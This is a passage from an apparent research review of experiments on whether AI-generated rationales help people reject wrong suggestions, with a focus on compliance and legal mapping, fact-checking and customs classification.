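The results probably overstate how much rationales would help reviewers of legal mappings. A solution to an exam problem is largely self-contained, so someone with school mathematics can check some of its steps without looking anything up. The main claims in the broker's rationale are about what section 314.4(c)(5) requires, and a reviewer without the regulation cannot check them. But compliance reviewers usually know their field better than these participants knew theirs, and may recognise a misdescribed rule from memory.

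The two-sided rationales were also fairly crude. In the paper's example, the model's answer is right, and the case against it lists mistakes that somebody might make, such as forgetting to halve an integral, but none that the model made. A reader who noticed this could take the weak objections as a sign that the answer was right. For a wrong answer, the same instruction might produce a real objection. Two-sided rationales may help a reader with no other evidence in this way, though the experiment didn't isolate the mechanism.

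### Reasons and sources for factual questions

A larger experiment gives clearer evidence that reasons raise acceptance of wrong answers too. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system, which was wrong half the time. The answer came with or without a paragraph of reasons, and with or without links to three sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations of correctness, reasons and sources, one per question.

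| What Theta provided | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, reasons and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Each question had two options, so this selection favours questions where the wrong answer sounds more likely. The absolute levels therefore mean little, but comparisons between the rows are still useful.

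Reasons raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 points and of wrong answers by about 7, averaged over the conditions with and without sources. They mostly made people accept more answers overall and did little to help them tell right from wrong. Palod and colleagues found a larger gap between the two effects, but their sample was less than half the size and their estimates are much noisier. The tasks also differed, since readers can sometimes spot a step that doesn't follow in a worked solution but have fewer chances to do so in a paragraph of plausible facts about South America.

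Sources without reasons lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6. When reasons were also present, acceptance of wrong answers was back up at 76.9%. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link. On questions Theta got wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time when they clicked a link and 24.2% when they had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the difference could partly be because those who clicked were more careful to begin with.

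A much smaller experiment looks more favourable to rationales. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another, with and without a language model's step-by-step explanation. Explanations raised their accuracy by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%. As with Reviewer B, though, a gain in overall accuracy doesn't show that people got better at rejecting wrong answers.

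### Why weak reasons persuade

Ratings from Kim and colleagues' experiment explain much of the general rise in acceptance. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. When responses cited no sources, the reasons for right answers averaged 5.52 and the reasons for wrong answers averaged 5.51. Answers without reasons scored below 3. Participants clearly valued having reasons, but on average their ratings of those reasons gave no indication of whether the answer was right.

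Reasons also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer without reasons, they wanted to ask one 65.3% of the time. With reasons, this fell to 27.6%, and their confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. For a compliance reviewer, the loss of follow-up questions might matter as much as the direct effect on acceptance, because an unasked question such as "does this cover customers too?" might have exposed the error.

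In both experiments, the models were given an answer and had to justify it. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the chosen answer was correct, even when it was wrong. A mapping tool that picks a provision and then writes the rationale works in a similar way. A tool that reasons before choosing might produce rationales that differ more between right and wrong suggestions.

Such defences probably work partly because they are fluent. Ibrahim and colleagues argue in their position paper on over-reliance that people confuse polish with reliability, and that language models imitate marks of expertise such as citations, structure and an assertive tone. A model can state an invented fact in the same tone as a true one. Kim and colleagues add that developers often train models on people's preferences between responses, and that people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations. If so, training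 may favour explanations that satisfy readers, whether or not they help readers find mistakes.

Palod and colleagues asked participants, after they judged each answer, whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached it. Participants called one-sided rationales helpful 83.0% of the time and reasoning traces 56.5%, although a different model had written the rationales after the fact. Based on counts reconstructed from the paper's percentages, people who saw traces accepted 43 of 51 wrong answers (84%) when they found the trace helpful and 11 of 49 (22%) when they didn't.

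However, finding a trace helpful was a real but weak sign of a right answer, and participants acted as though it were a strong one. Traces that people found helpful led to right answers 55% of the time, against 44% for the rest. People also rated the traces after making their judgment, so they may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) supports that second reading. It tested whether people could detect errors in chains of reasoning, and found that their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who agreed more also detected fewer errors. This is a correlation, and people may have agreed because they missed the errors. Still, a reviewer who already expects a control to match a provision may read the rationale mainly as confirmation.

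### Contradictions inside a rationale

A reviewer without the source text can still check a rationale for contradictions. In a preliminary study with 16 people, Kim and colleagues noticed that participants treated contradictions as a warning. Kim and colleagues then checked the reasons they had prepared for the main experiment and found contradictions in 3 of the 12 sets for wrong answers and none of the 12 for right answers. In the Brazil example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half.

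Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose reasons contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those whose reasons were consistent and about 73% of those given without reasons. A contradiction therefore mostly cancelled the persuasive effect of giving reasons, but participants still accepted most of these answers. This comparison is weak evidence because the contradictions arose by accident in just three questions, which may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

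In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) mainly studied how short videos about language models change people's beliefs, but they also tested the effect properly in a follow-up with 604 people that reused the factual questions. Every answer now came with reasons and no sources, and the researchers put contradictions into half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. For instance, one response correctly said that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, then said that the government had banned diving there completely.

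Chen and colleagues found that people accepted 85% of answers with consistent reasons and 62% of answers with contradictory ones. Acceptance was somewhat higher for wrong answers than for right ones (80% vs. 71%), though not significantly so. It had also been higher for wrong answers in the earlier experiment, when answers were shown without reasons. People who had watched a video presenting language models as machines were especially wary of contradictions, and accepted only 57% of answers with contradictory reasons.

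The second experiment confirms that people respond to contradictions, but this couldn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones there, because both contained contradictions equally often. Contradictions help a reviewer only to the extent that they are more common in rationales for wrong suggestions. A contradiction also indicates only that some statement is false, and that statement might be a side remark, as in the Port Royal example, where the answer was right.

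The first experiment's materials are a favourable case for reviewers. Rejecting every answer whose rationale contained a contradiction would have caught 3 of the 12 wrong answers and lost none of the right ones. Finding no contradiction is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Of the 21 rationales without one, 12 supported right answers, so the chance of a right answer would rise from 50% to only 57%. If a tool were right 90% of the time, with contradictions in a quarter of its rationales for wrong answers and none of those for right answers, the chance would rise from 90% to about 92%.

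The strategy gets worse quickly if right suggestions sometimes have contradictory rationales too. Suppose 5% of them do. Out of 1,000 suggestions, 900 of them right, 45 right ones and 25 wrong ones would then have contradictory rationales. A reviewer who rejected all 70 would reject more right suggestions than wrong ones. It would be better to send them to somebody who has the source text. Newer models may also contradict themselves less often than the 2024 version of ChatGPT that wrote the first experiment's rationales, which would leave reviewers fewer contradictions to notice.

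People also have to notice the contradiction. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people recruited from university classes looked for errors in GPT-5's reasoning, which was usually about four steps long. The researchers had planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the examples. Participants located 95.5% of the planted errors in plain step-by-step reasoning, but only 57.1% when the model first set out a plan and then carried it out. Yet more participants named the plan format as their favourite than any other.

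Each percentage comes from only about two dozen judgments. Participants also knew they were looking for errors and had the original problem beside the reasoning, which made the task easier. Lim and colleagues show that people can find a mistake in a short argument when that is their only task. A reviewer who has already checked dozens of suggestions that morning is less likely to read that closely.

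The broker's rationale would pass a consistency check anyway, because its statements don't contradict each other. But it leaves out the words "any individual". If it had quoted them, a reviewer could have compared them with the control and found the gap without opening the regulation.

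## What changes when reviewers can check the reasons against the source text?

The broker's reviewer can catch the error in the rationale by opening the regulation. A rationale could make this check quicker or make it seem unnecessary. Experiments in which people could see some or all of the source material provide evidence of both effects.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Its main example is an AI system that reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the system draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. This resembles NP-complete problems, where finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a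 proposed one is quick.

Most explanations in earlier research didn't give readers enough to check the system's answer. A system that wrongly classes a film review as positive might highlight a sentence praising the special effects, while the rest of the review calls the film terrible. The highlight shows what influenced the system, but the reader still has to read the whole review to check the classification. By contrast, a highlighted sentence stating that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm his birthplace, if the reader trusts the source.

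Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answers in five of them, and in those five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but people also did that well with only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves with the results already known, and knowing that an explanation helped could have made them more likely to judge it verifiable.

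How easily reviewers can check a mapping depends on what it asserts. Quotations from the control and the provision are enough to show that the broker's control relates to multi-factor authentication, but not to confirm that it "fully" satisfies the provision.

Checking that no other provision fits better is harder still. Fok and Weld describe a similar problem, in which an AI must say which of a maze's three exits has the shortest path. They predict that drawing only the path to the chosen exit would help little, because people couldn't compare it with the other two, while drawing all three paths would help a lot. Similarly, a rationale that discusses only the chosen provision doesn't help reviewers compare it with the alternatives.

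Finding an error in a rationale may not show whether the mapping is right, because a correct mapping can come with a faulty rationale. A reviewer who finds such an error still has to check the mapping, and has saved no time.

### When checking is worth the effort

Even an easy check takes some effort, and people may not make it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the costs and benefits of checking, though not necessarily consciously. A simple version of this idea is that a reviewer checks a suggestion when

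$$p \times q \times L > c$$

Here *p* is the reviewer's estimate of the chance of an error, *q* is the chance that checking would catch it, *L* is the loss from missing it, and *c* is the effort checking takes.

Suppose a missed error in the broker's record leads to 100 minutes of later work, and the reviewer believes 10% of suggestions are wrong. Checking a suggestion takes 6 minutes and catches half of the errors, because the reviewer often overlooks the definitions. A check then saves 0.10 × 0.50 × 100 = 5 minutes on average, which is less than the 6 minutes it takes. The table shows how different rationales could change this. All the figures are invented.

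| What the reviewer gets | Believed chance of error | Catch rate | Expected saving | Cost of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 10% | 50% | 5 min | 6 min | No |
| A rationale that quotes the provision | 10% | 50% | 5 min | 3 min | Yes |
| A rationale that mentions the definition | 10% | 80% | 8 min | 6 min | Yes |
| A rationale that does both | 10% | 80% | 8 min | 3 min | Yes |
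| The same, but so convincing that errors seem unlikely | 2% | 80% | 1.6 min | 3 min | No |

In the last row, the rationale reduces the effort of checking and raises the catch rate, but the reviewer no longer checks. At those values, anyone who puts the chance of error below 3.75% will skip the check.

If rationales help reviewers catch errors but also lead them to check fewer suggestions, the two effects can cancel out. For example, if reviewers check 80% of suggestions, catch half of the errors among them, and accept whatever they don't check, they accept 60% of wrong suggestions. If a rationale raises the catch rate to 80% but reviewers now check only half of the suggestions, they still accept 60% of the wrong ones.

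Kim and colleagues found that people rated the reasons for right and wrong answers almost equally highly, so a convincing rationale may make reviewers think an error is less likely when the actual chance of error hasn't changed. Skipping some checks would be harmless if rationales for right suggestions were reliably more convincing than rationales for wrong ones.

Accepting a suggestion unchecked can also be sensible, even if it later turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. The person should follow the AI when in doubt, and one unlucky error doesn't make that a bad policy. They would therefore judge reliance by what someone could reasonably expect at the time. A company still needs to count false acceptances because the errors stay in its record, but the remedy may be a better tool or an easier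 check rather than a more diligent reviewer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. In the easy and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could see the path. This fits the account, because the path saves a lot of work only when the maze is hard to solve unaided.

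The format of the explanation also mattered. When it was a written list of moves ("left, left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as with no explanation. When 15 people saw paths that turned blue after crossing a wall, they accepted no wrong suggestions. A rationale that cites "section 314.4(c)(5)" without quoting it has a drawback similar to that of the written list, since the reader has to go back and forth between two texts to use it.

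People also checked more carefully, and accepted fewer wrong suggestions, when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent. This suggests that the loss in the formula is the reviewer's own loss. A company may have a lot to lose from an error, but the reviewer has little reason to check if nobody ever traces errors back to them.

The mazes were a favourable test for explanations because whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its path visibly crossed a wall, so a careful person could always catch the error. A rationale for a wrong mapping, like the broker's, may contain no such obvious sign of the error.

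### The full source, retrieved passages or a rationale

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, tested a task much closer to a reviewer's job. They recruited 162 Americans online and asked each of them to mark 15 answers as correct or incorrect. An AI system had supposedly extracted the answers from three news articles about the conservation of threatened animals. Each article had five questions, such as where the study took place and what it found.

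The model's original answers were all correct, so the researchers also had it write plausible wrong ones, which made up about 30% of the answers participants saw. One article described how feeding predators had protected the eggs and chicks of the capercaillie, a large grouse. The correct answer for the main finding was that predators raided 22% of nests instead of 53%, and that the number of chicks per hen rose by 130%. The wrong answer was that breeding success rose by 35% and predator sightings fell by 70%.

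Each participant had one of three aids. Some could read and search the full article. Others saw retrieved passages, the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the question and answer. The rest saw a model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
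| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| False acceptance rate (calculated) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| False rejection rate (calculated) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

People who had explanations accepted far more of the wrong answers. But a company that measured only speed and accuracy might well choose the explanations, because the differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.08).

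The last two rows are calculated from the published averages. Accuracy counts right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, while the acceptance rate counts all accepted answers, right or wrong. Subtracting accuracy from the acceptance rate therefore gives wrong answers accepted minus wrong answers rejected, which is 86.5 − 80.8 = 5.7 points for the explanation group. Since 30% of answers were wrong, the wrong answers people accepted made up 17.85% of all answers, and those they rejected made up 12.15%. Dividing 17.85 by 30 gives a false acceptance rate of 59.5%. The calculation assumes that exactly 30% of answers were wrong in every group, but Irons and colleagues also tested the wrong answers separately and found that the explanation group did significantly worse on them than either of the other groups.

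People with the full article and people with passages separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, with both groups scoring about 65 points on the crude measure of discrimination. The explanation group scored just under 40. The passage group was stricter than the article group and took 28% less time.

Explanations would look even better with a more accurate tool. If 90% of its answers were right and people behaved the same way, their accuracy would be about 92% with explanations, 89% with the full article and 84% with passages. But per 1,000 answers, people with explanations would accept about 33 more wrong answers than people with the full article, while wrongly rejecting about 65 fewer right ones and saving between five and six hours. That trade-off might be acceptable for a database of newspaper articles, but it seems poor for a record of legal duties.

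Participants didn't notice that they were missing more errors. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgments. The explanation group trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the other groups did (5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 with the article and 4.3 with passages). But it didn't trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted the article or passages. Irons and colleagues connect the result to older automation research, which found that people generally benefit when a machine gathers information for them but get worse at catching errors when it also recommends a decision.

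### Simple and complex answers

Irons and colleagues also split the questions into two types. Questions about the study's location and the technology it used have short, simple answers. Questions about the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions need a list or a summary that draws on several parts of the article.

For simple answers, accuracy was about the same whichever aid people had. For complex answers, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with explanations (p = 0.02). Accuracy with passages fell between the two and was not significantly worse than with the full article (p = 0.08). The explanation group accepted complex answers most often, and the passage group least often. Irons and colleagues speculate that people tended to reject an answer when the passages didn't contain enough to confirm it.

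This was an exploratory analysis, but the distinction seems relevant to mapping. A short extract can answer a simple question, such as whether a control mentions multi-factor authentication. Whether the control fully satisfies the provision is closer to the complex questions, because the answer depends on a definition and an exception as well as the main rule. A search for the suggestion's wording would probably find section 314.4(c)(5) but could easily miss the definition in section 314.2(j).

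### How far the experiment carries over

The participants were members of the public who had no stake in the answers beyond their pay. A compliance specialist would have more to lose from a wrong answer and would probably know where to look in the text. But a regulation is harder to read than a news article, and its exceptions may be many pages from the rule they modify.

The explanations were also unusually one-sided. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct. Participants who believed this had good reason to treat the explanation as an independent second opinion. For some wrong answers, the model instead explained why the answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations in the study, so people presumably accepted more than 60% of the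 wrong answers that the model justified.

The times also need careful interpretation because they cover only correct judgments. The researchers also dropped articles for which participants hadn't opened the aid they were given, or had opened it for too few answers. The results therefore describe people who opened the aid, which a company's average reviewer may do less often.

Most importantly, people with rationales could not open the article. The experiment compares rationales with the source text, so it shows what a company risks by giving reviewers rationales instead of the text, but not what happens when reviewers have both.

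### Giving people the evidence and a rationale

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested model explanations together with source passages. Eighty people recruited online each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be hard to judge. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw either ten retrieved Wikipedia passages, an explanation by GPT-3.5 (now a very old model), both, or a two-sided rationale. The explanations reached the right verdict for 78% of the claims.

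Because each claim was either true or false, the paper's accuracy figures also show how often people's answers matched the model's verdict:

| What people saw | Matched the model when it was right | Matched the model when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passages | 79% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 65% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 2.7 |

With no help, people's verdicts matched the model's 61% of the time when the model was right and 51% when it was wrong. With only an explanation, people decided quickly but agreed with nearly two thirds of the model's wrong verdicts. The two-sided rationales lowered that share to 44%, but people then agreed with only 73% of the model's right verdicts.

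People who saw passages along with the explanation took almost three times as long as those who saw the explanation alone, and seemed to do a little better when the model's verdict was wrong. Si and colleagues call this reduction in over-reliance significant in their introduction, but it wasn't in their own test (p = 0.15). They also conclude that the combination is no better than passages alone, but with only 16 people per group, the study was too small to establish that either.

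Participants' comments show that access to the passages changed how they caught errors. When the explanation was wrong, people who had only the explanation and still answered correctly most often did so by noticing that it contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). Among those who also had the passages, 63.5% relied on the passages and 15.9% on a contradiction. Being able to check the passages helps reviewers because a wrong rationale can still be internally consistent.

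The search that found the passages missed some of the evidence needed for 18.5% of the claims. The model had written its explanations from the same passages, and its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6% when evidence was missing. People's accuracy fell too. A mapping tool that shows reviewers only the extracts it gave the model has the same weakness, because a missing exception can mislead both the model and the reviewer. Reviewers need a way to open the rest of the document.

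A newer and larger study found less harm from rationales. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict and a certainty percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could click to open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the certainty was higher or lower, and a third saw no explanation. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

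Both kinds of explanation discussed specific parts of the evidence. One claim, which the AI judged false, was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The explanation quoted a document saying that "a good wind site could generate it in three years or less", and participants could open the document and find those words.

People used 35.5% of the AI's wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the AI's certainty. None of these differences was significant. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily lead to over-reliance when people have the evidence in front of them. That is a fair reading, but the study doesn't rule out a moderate effect. A rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent puts the effect of explaining the verdict between a 4-point fall and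 a 12-point rise.

Choosing to do more research is also easier than rejecting a mapping, since participants didn't have to do the research. People have more reason to be careful with a tool that is wrong half the time than with one that is usually right.

(*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the source of the correlations between explanations, evidence and reliance described earlier, is a doctoral thesis that reprints this study as a chapter. It is the same experiment, so it doesn't count as separate support.)

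### What the rationale adds to the evidence

Kim and colleagues' experiment on factual questions also included some people who had only links to sources and others who had links and a paragraph of reasons. Together with the two fact-checking studies, it allows a rough estimate of what a rationale adds when people already have some evidence.

| Study | Evidence available | Change in right answers accepted | Change in wrong answers accepted |
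|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Ten passages | +8 points | +11 points |
| Kim and colleagues | Three links | +7 points | +9 points |
| Warren and colleagues, reasons for the verdict | Two documents | +3 points | +4 points |
| Warren and colleagues, reasons for the AI's certainty | Two documents | −1 point | −3 points |

In the first three rows, adding a rationale raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. The explanations of certainty slightly lowered acceptance of both. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers changed by at most about three points in either direction, so these studies show no sign that a rationale helped people tell right answers from wrong ones once they had evidence.

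The first row is the weakest because people who had only passages didn't see the model's verdict, so some of the increase may come from seeing the verdict rather than the reasons for it. Several of the differences could also be due to chance. In all three studies, the evidence was short or the question was simple. The maze experiments suggest that a rationale might help more with a 200-page regulation, where finding the relevant words is most of the work, but none of the three studies tested this.

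### How often people open the evidence

Evidence can only help people who look at it, and most people don't follow the links an AI system gives to outside pages. Warren and colleagues report that participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, and about 7% of the time in an earlier experiment on medical questions.

People looked at the evidence much more often when it was one click away on the same screen. In the study by Warren and colleagues, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. Convenience probably explains much of this, although the fact-checking task may also have encouraged people to look.

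Explanations reduced checking even there. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the evidence, compared with 57% of those who saw the verdict explained and 55% of those who saw the AI's certainty explained. The cost-benefit account predicts this if a rationale makes errors seem less likely. But people used wrong verdicts about as often in all three groups, so skipping documents may not have mattered much. The explanations already quoted the most relevant parts, and one participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic from reading them. Reading the explanation instead of the documents is safe only if the quotations are accurate and complete. The researchers had checked and edited these explanations, which nobody does for the output of a working mapping tool.

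People will also ignore a rationale if they have the source and enough time. In a pilot for the same study, Warren and colleagues asked participants only whether each claim was true, and participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then asked whether to use the AI's verdict instead and added a five-minute limit, partly to make people engage with the AI. A reviewer deciding whether a control meets a provision is in the same position as the pilot participants, at least until the deadline gets close.

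Few other studies measure checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people handle mistaken AI output. All 18 examine whether people relied on the output, but only six examine whether they tried to verify it. Blanchard and colleagues point out that being sceptical, checking, finding the error and rejecting the answer are separate steps, and that someone can fail at any of them. A reviewer may open the right provision, which a log would record as a check, but miss the words "any individual" and accept the suggestion.

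In legal work, most figures on checking are self-reported. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. The paper suggests that students start checking after a bad experience. That would fit the formula, since seeing errors makes people think another is more likely. But the cause could also run the other way, because students who check more will find more fabricated citations. The survey used a convenience sample and didn't observe anyone checking.

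The same paper shows how a reviewer's overall impression of a tool can mislead. John and colleagues gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law. On two groups of ten problems about basic doctrine, the chatbots got 80% to 100% right. On the ten problems about a remedy that Parliament had changed in 2018, they got 50% to 70% right. Ten problems is a small sample, but a reviewer who concluded from the basic problems that the tool is nearly always right would check too little on the amended law.

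### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Some lawyers doubt that AI is worth using if they have to check everything it produces. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify the output by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. Lawyers must stand by the accuracy of everything they give a court or client, but AI tools make mistakes and don't reveal how they reached an answer. In Yuvaraj's view, the loss from a missed error is so large that lawyers must always check, however reliable the tool seems.

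In a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the verification-value paradox a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review. In Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a legal practitioner objects that the paradox doesn't rest on new empirical evidence, and that firms adopt AI to save time on particular parts of a case rather than on everything. Both objections seem right, and they mean the answer depends on the task.

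The experiments support part of the argument. In the study by Si and colleagues, an explanation saved a minute and a half per claim compared with reading passages, but not when people read both. A rationale may therefore save little or no time for a lawyer who has to read the source anyway. But presenting the source in a better way can save time. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the three passages cut checking time by more than a quarter with no visible loss of discrimination, at least on short articles.

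The larger saving should come from the suggestion itself, because finding a provision usually takes longer than confirming it. Suppose a company has 100 controls, and mapping each one unaided takes 20 minutes. With a model's suggestions, the reviewer spends 6 minutes checking each one against the regulation, then redoes the ten that are wrong at 20 minutes each. The total falls from 2,000 minutes to 800, a saving of 60%, even though the reviewer checked every suggestion.

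But this covers only the links that the model proposed. To check that no link is missing, somebody has to search the rest of the regulation for every control. If that takes another 12 minutes per control, the total is back to 2,000 minutes and no time is saved. These figures are invented, and Irons and colleagues' experiment can't supply real ones because they did not time people extracting the answers from scratch. Still, the example suggests that Yuvaraj's claim is most plausible when a record has to be complete, and much less so when a reviewer only has to confirm individual links.

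## What do studies of regulatory and customs mapping show?

Most of the experiments described so far used trivia, exam problems or news articles, but researchers have also studied people working with regulations, tariff codes and court files. Many of their results concern how long the work took or what people thought, so they can't show whether people reject wrong suggestions.

### Explained links to healthcare requirements

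One small experiment isolated the effect of explanations on mapping decisions. In *Generating and Visualizing Trace Link Explanations*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2022) studied requirements tracing, in which software engineers check suggested links between project texts. They showed explanations for some links and hid them for others.

The 30 links came from three projects. One project linked the features of WorldVista, a health-records system for US veterans, to regulatory requirements from the Certification Commission for Health Information Technology. The other two concerned a NASA space telescope and a train-control system. Eighteen links were correct and 12 were incorrect. Eight graduate students with some software project experience judged every link as correct, incorrect or "don't know". Four saw explanations for one half of the links, and the other four saw them for the other half.

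Liu and colleagues' software picks out the technical terms in the two texts, looks them up in project glossaries and on the web, and shows a definition when the user points at a term. It also colours the concepts that the texts share and draws lines between related ones. It gives no argument that the link is right. In the paper's opening example, one text requires a robot to move to its next position, and the other requires "the RCU" to publish an "AckermannDriveStamped message". The texts share no meaningful words, but a reader who learns that the message is a drive command can see why somebody linked them.

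The students vetted links more accurately with explanations than without (p = 0.02), and the effect was large by the usual convention (d = 0.82). The difference was not significant within any single project, including the healthcare one (p = 0.22). The healthcare result is weak evidence either way, because students made only 40 judgments of those links with explanations and 40 without.

Liu and colleagues report accuracy over all links together, so we don't know whether the students rejected more of the wrong ones when they had explanations. Separate figures would have been very noisy, because the design gives only 48 judgments of wrong links with explanations and 48 without. A difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be chance.

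The "don't know" option also makes the result harder to interpret. Many students chose it when they weren't shown an explanation, usually because they didn't recognise the terms. In an invented example, suppose a student judges 15 links without explanations and gets 8 right and 3 wrong, and answers "don't know" for the other 4. With explanations, the same student gets 10 right and 5 wrong. If "don't know" counts as a miss, accuracy rises from 53% to 67%, but the student also makes two more wrong decisions. In a company, "don't know" may be a useful answer, because the link can then go to someone who knows the terms.

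The students liked the explanations, and Liu and colleagues thought the explanations helped them decide faster, but nobody timed the work. All eight students were also new to the three fields. A compliance specialist already knows what multi-factor authentication is and would gain less from a definition. The benefit might carry over better to reviewers who know only one side of a mapping, such as a lawyer reading a firewall policy.

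In the broker's case, this kind of software could well show the reviewer the definition of "information system", which the model's rationale ignored. It would probably not highlight "any individual", because it filters out common phrases. Colouring shared concepts also draws attention to what two texts have in common, whereas the broker's problem is what the control leaves out. Still, one student reported that seeing "drug interactions" highlighted had helped them notice what a requirement excluded.

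Definitions can be wrong too. Of the 16 definitions the software found by searching the web, 15 were correct, as were 65 of the 73 sentences it found to show how a term is used. But it found no correct expansions for the telescope project's acronyms, which rarely appear online. A company's internal abbreviations would presumably cause the same problem.

### Tariff codes in Korea

Customs officers map products to the Harmonized System, an international list of 5,387 six-digit codes. The code affects how much tax the importer pays. In Korea, for example, the tariff was 8% on televisions but zero on computer monitors. Smartwatches caused an international dispute because some countries classified them as watches and others as wireless communication devices. In 2014 a World Customs Organization committee classified them as wireless communication devices, which saved one manufacturer about $13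 million a year.

*Classification of Goods Using Text Descriptions With Sentences Retrieval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool built with the Korea Customs Service for classifying electrical goods. A language model, small by current standards, reads the product description and suggests three headings (the first four digits of the code), with a confidence score for each. For each heading, the tool shows up to seven sentences from the official manual that explains the codes. It then suggests three full six-digit codes and shows similar past decisions under each one.

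The officer gets retrieved passages but no rationale, as the term is used here, because the screen shows no argument for a particular code. The officer also gets material on all the candidates, which should make them easier to compare. Fok and Weld predicted a similar benefit for the three-exit maze if the AI drew the path to each exit.

In the 2021 paper's one worked example, a digital camera, three of the four passages the tool found matched the four sentences that customs experts had quoted from the manual to justify the code. The fourth was just the word "PARTS". The passages are more useful to officers than to the model, because feeding them into the model didn't improve its list. The right code was among its three suggestions 93.7% of the time with the passages and 95.5% without.

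Lee, Kim and colleagues later extended the tool and tested it on 5,000 recent cases in *Explainable Product Classification for Customs* (2023). The right code was among its three suggestions 93.9% of the time. Their user study with 32 customs experts found that the suggestions and their supporting documents could substantially reduce the time and effort of a review. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), which proposes a newer system that applies the tariff rules step by step, describes the Korean tool's explanations as past rulings, so the extended tool also seems to rely on retrieved text.

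The study's main strength is that its participants do this work for a living. But its result is for the suggestions and supporting documents combined. The suggestions alone might account for most of the saving, since they narrow thousands of possible codes to three.

The headline finding about saving time and effort also doesn't show whether officers reject wrong codes. The list included the right code in 93.9% of the 5,000 cases, so it was missing in about 305. An officer who picks from the list in one of those cases will be wrong, and three sets of well-chosen passages could make the officer less likely to suspect that the right code isn't listed.

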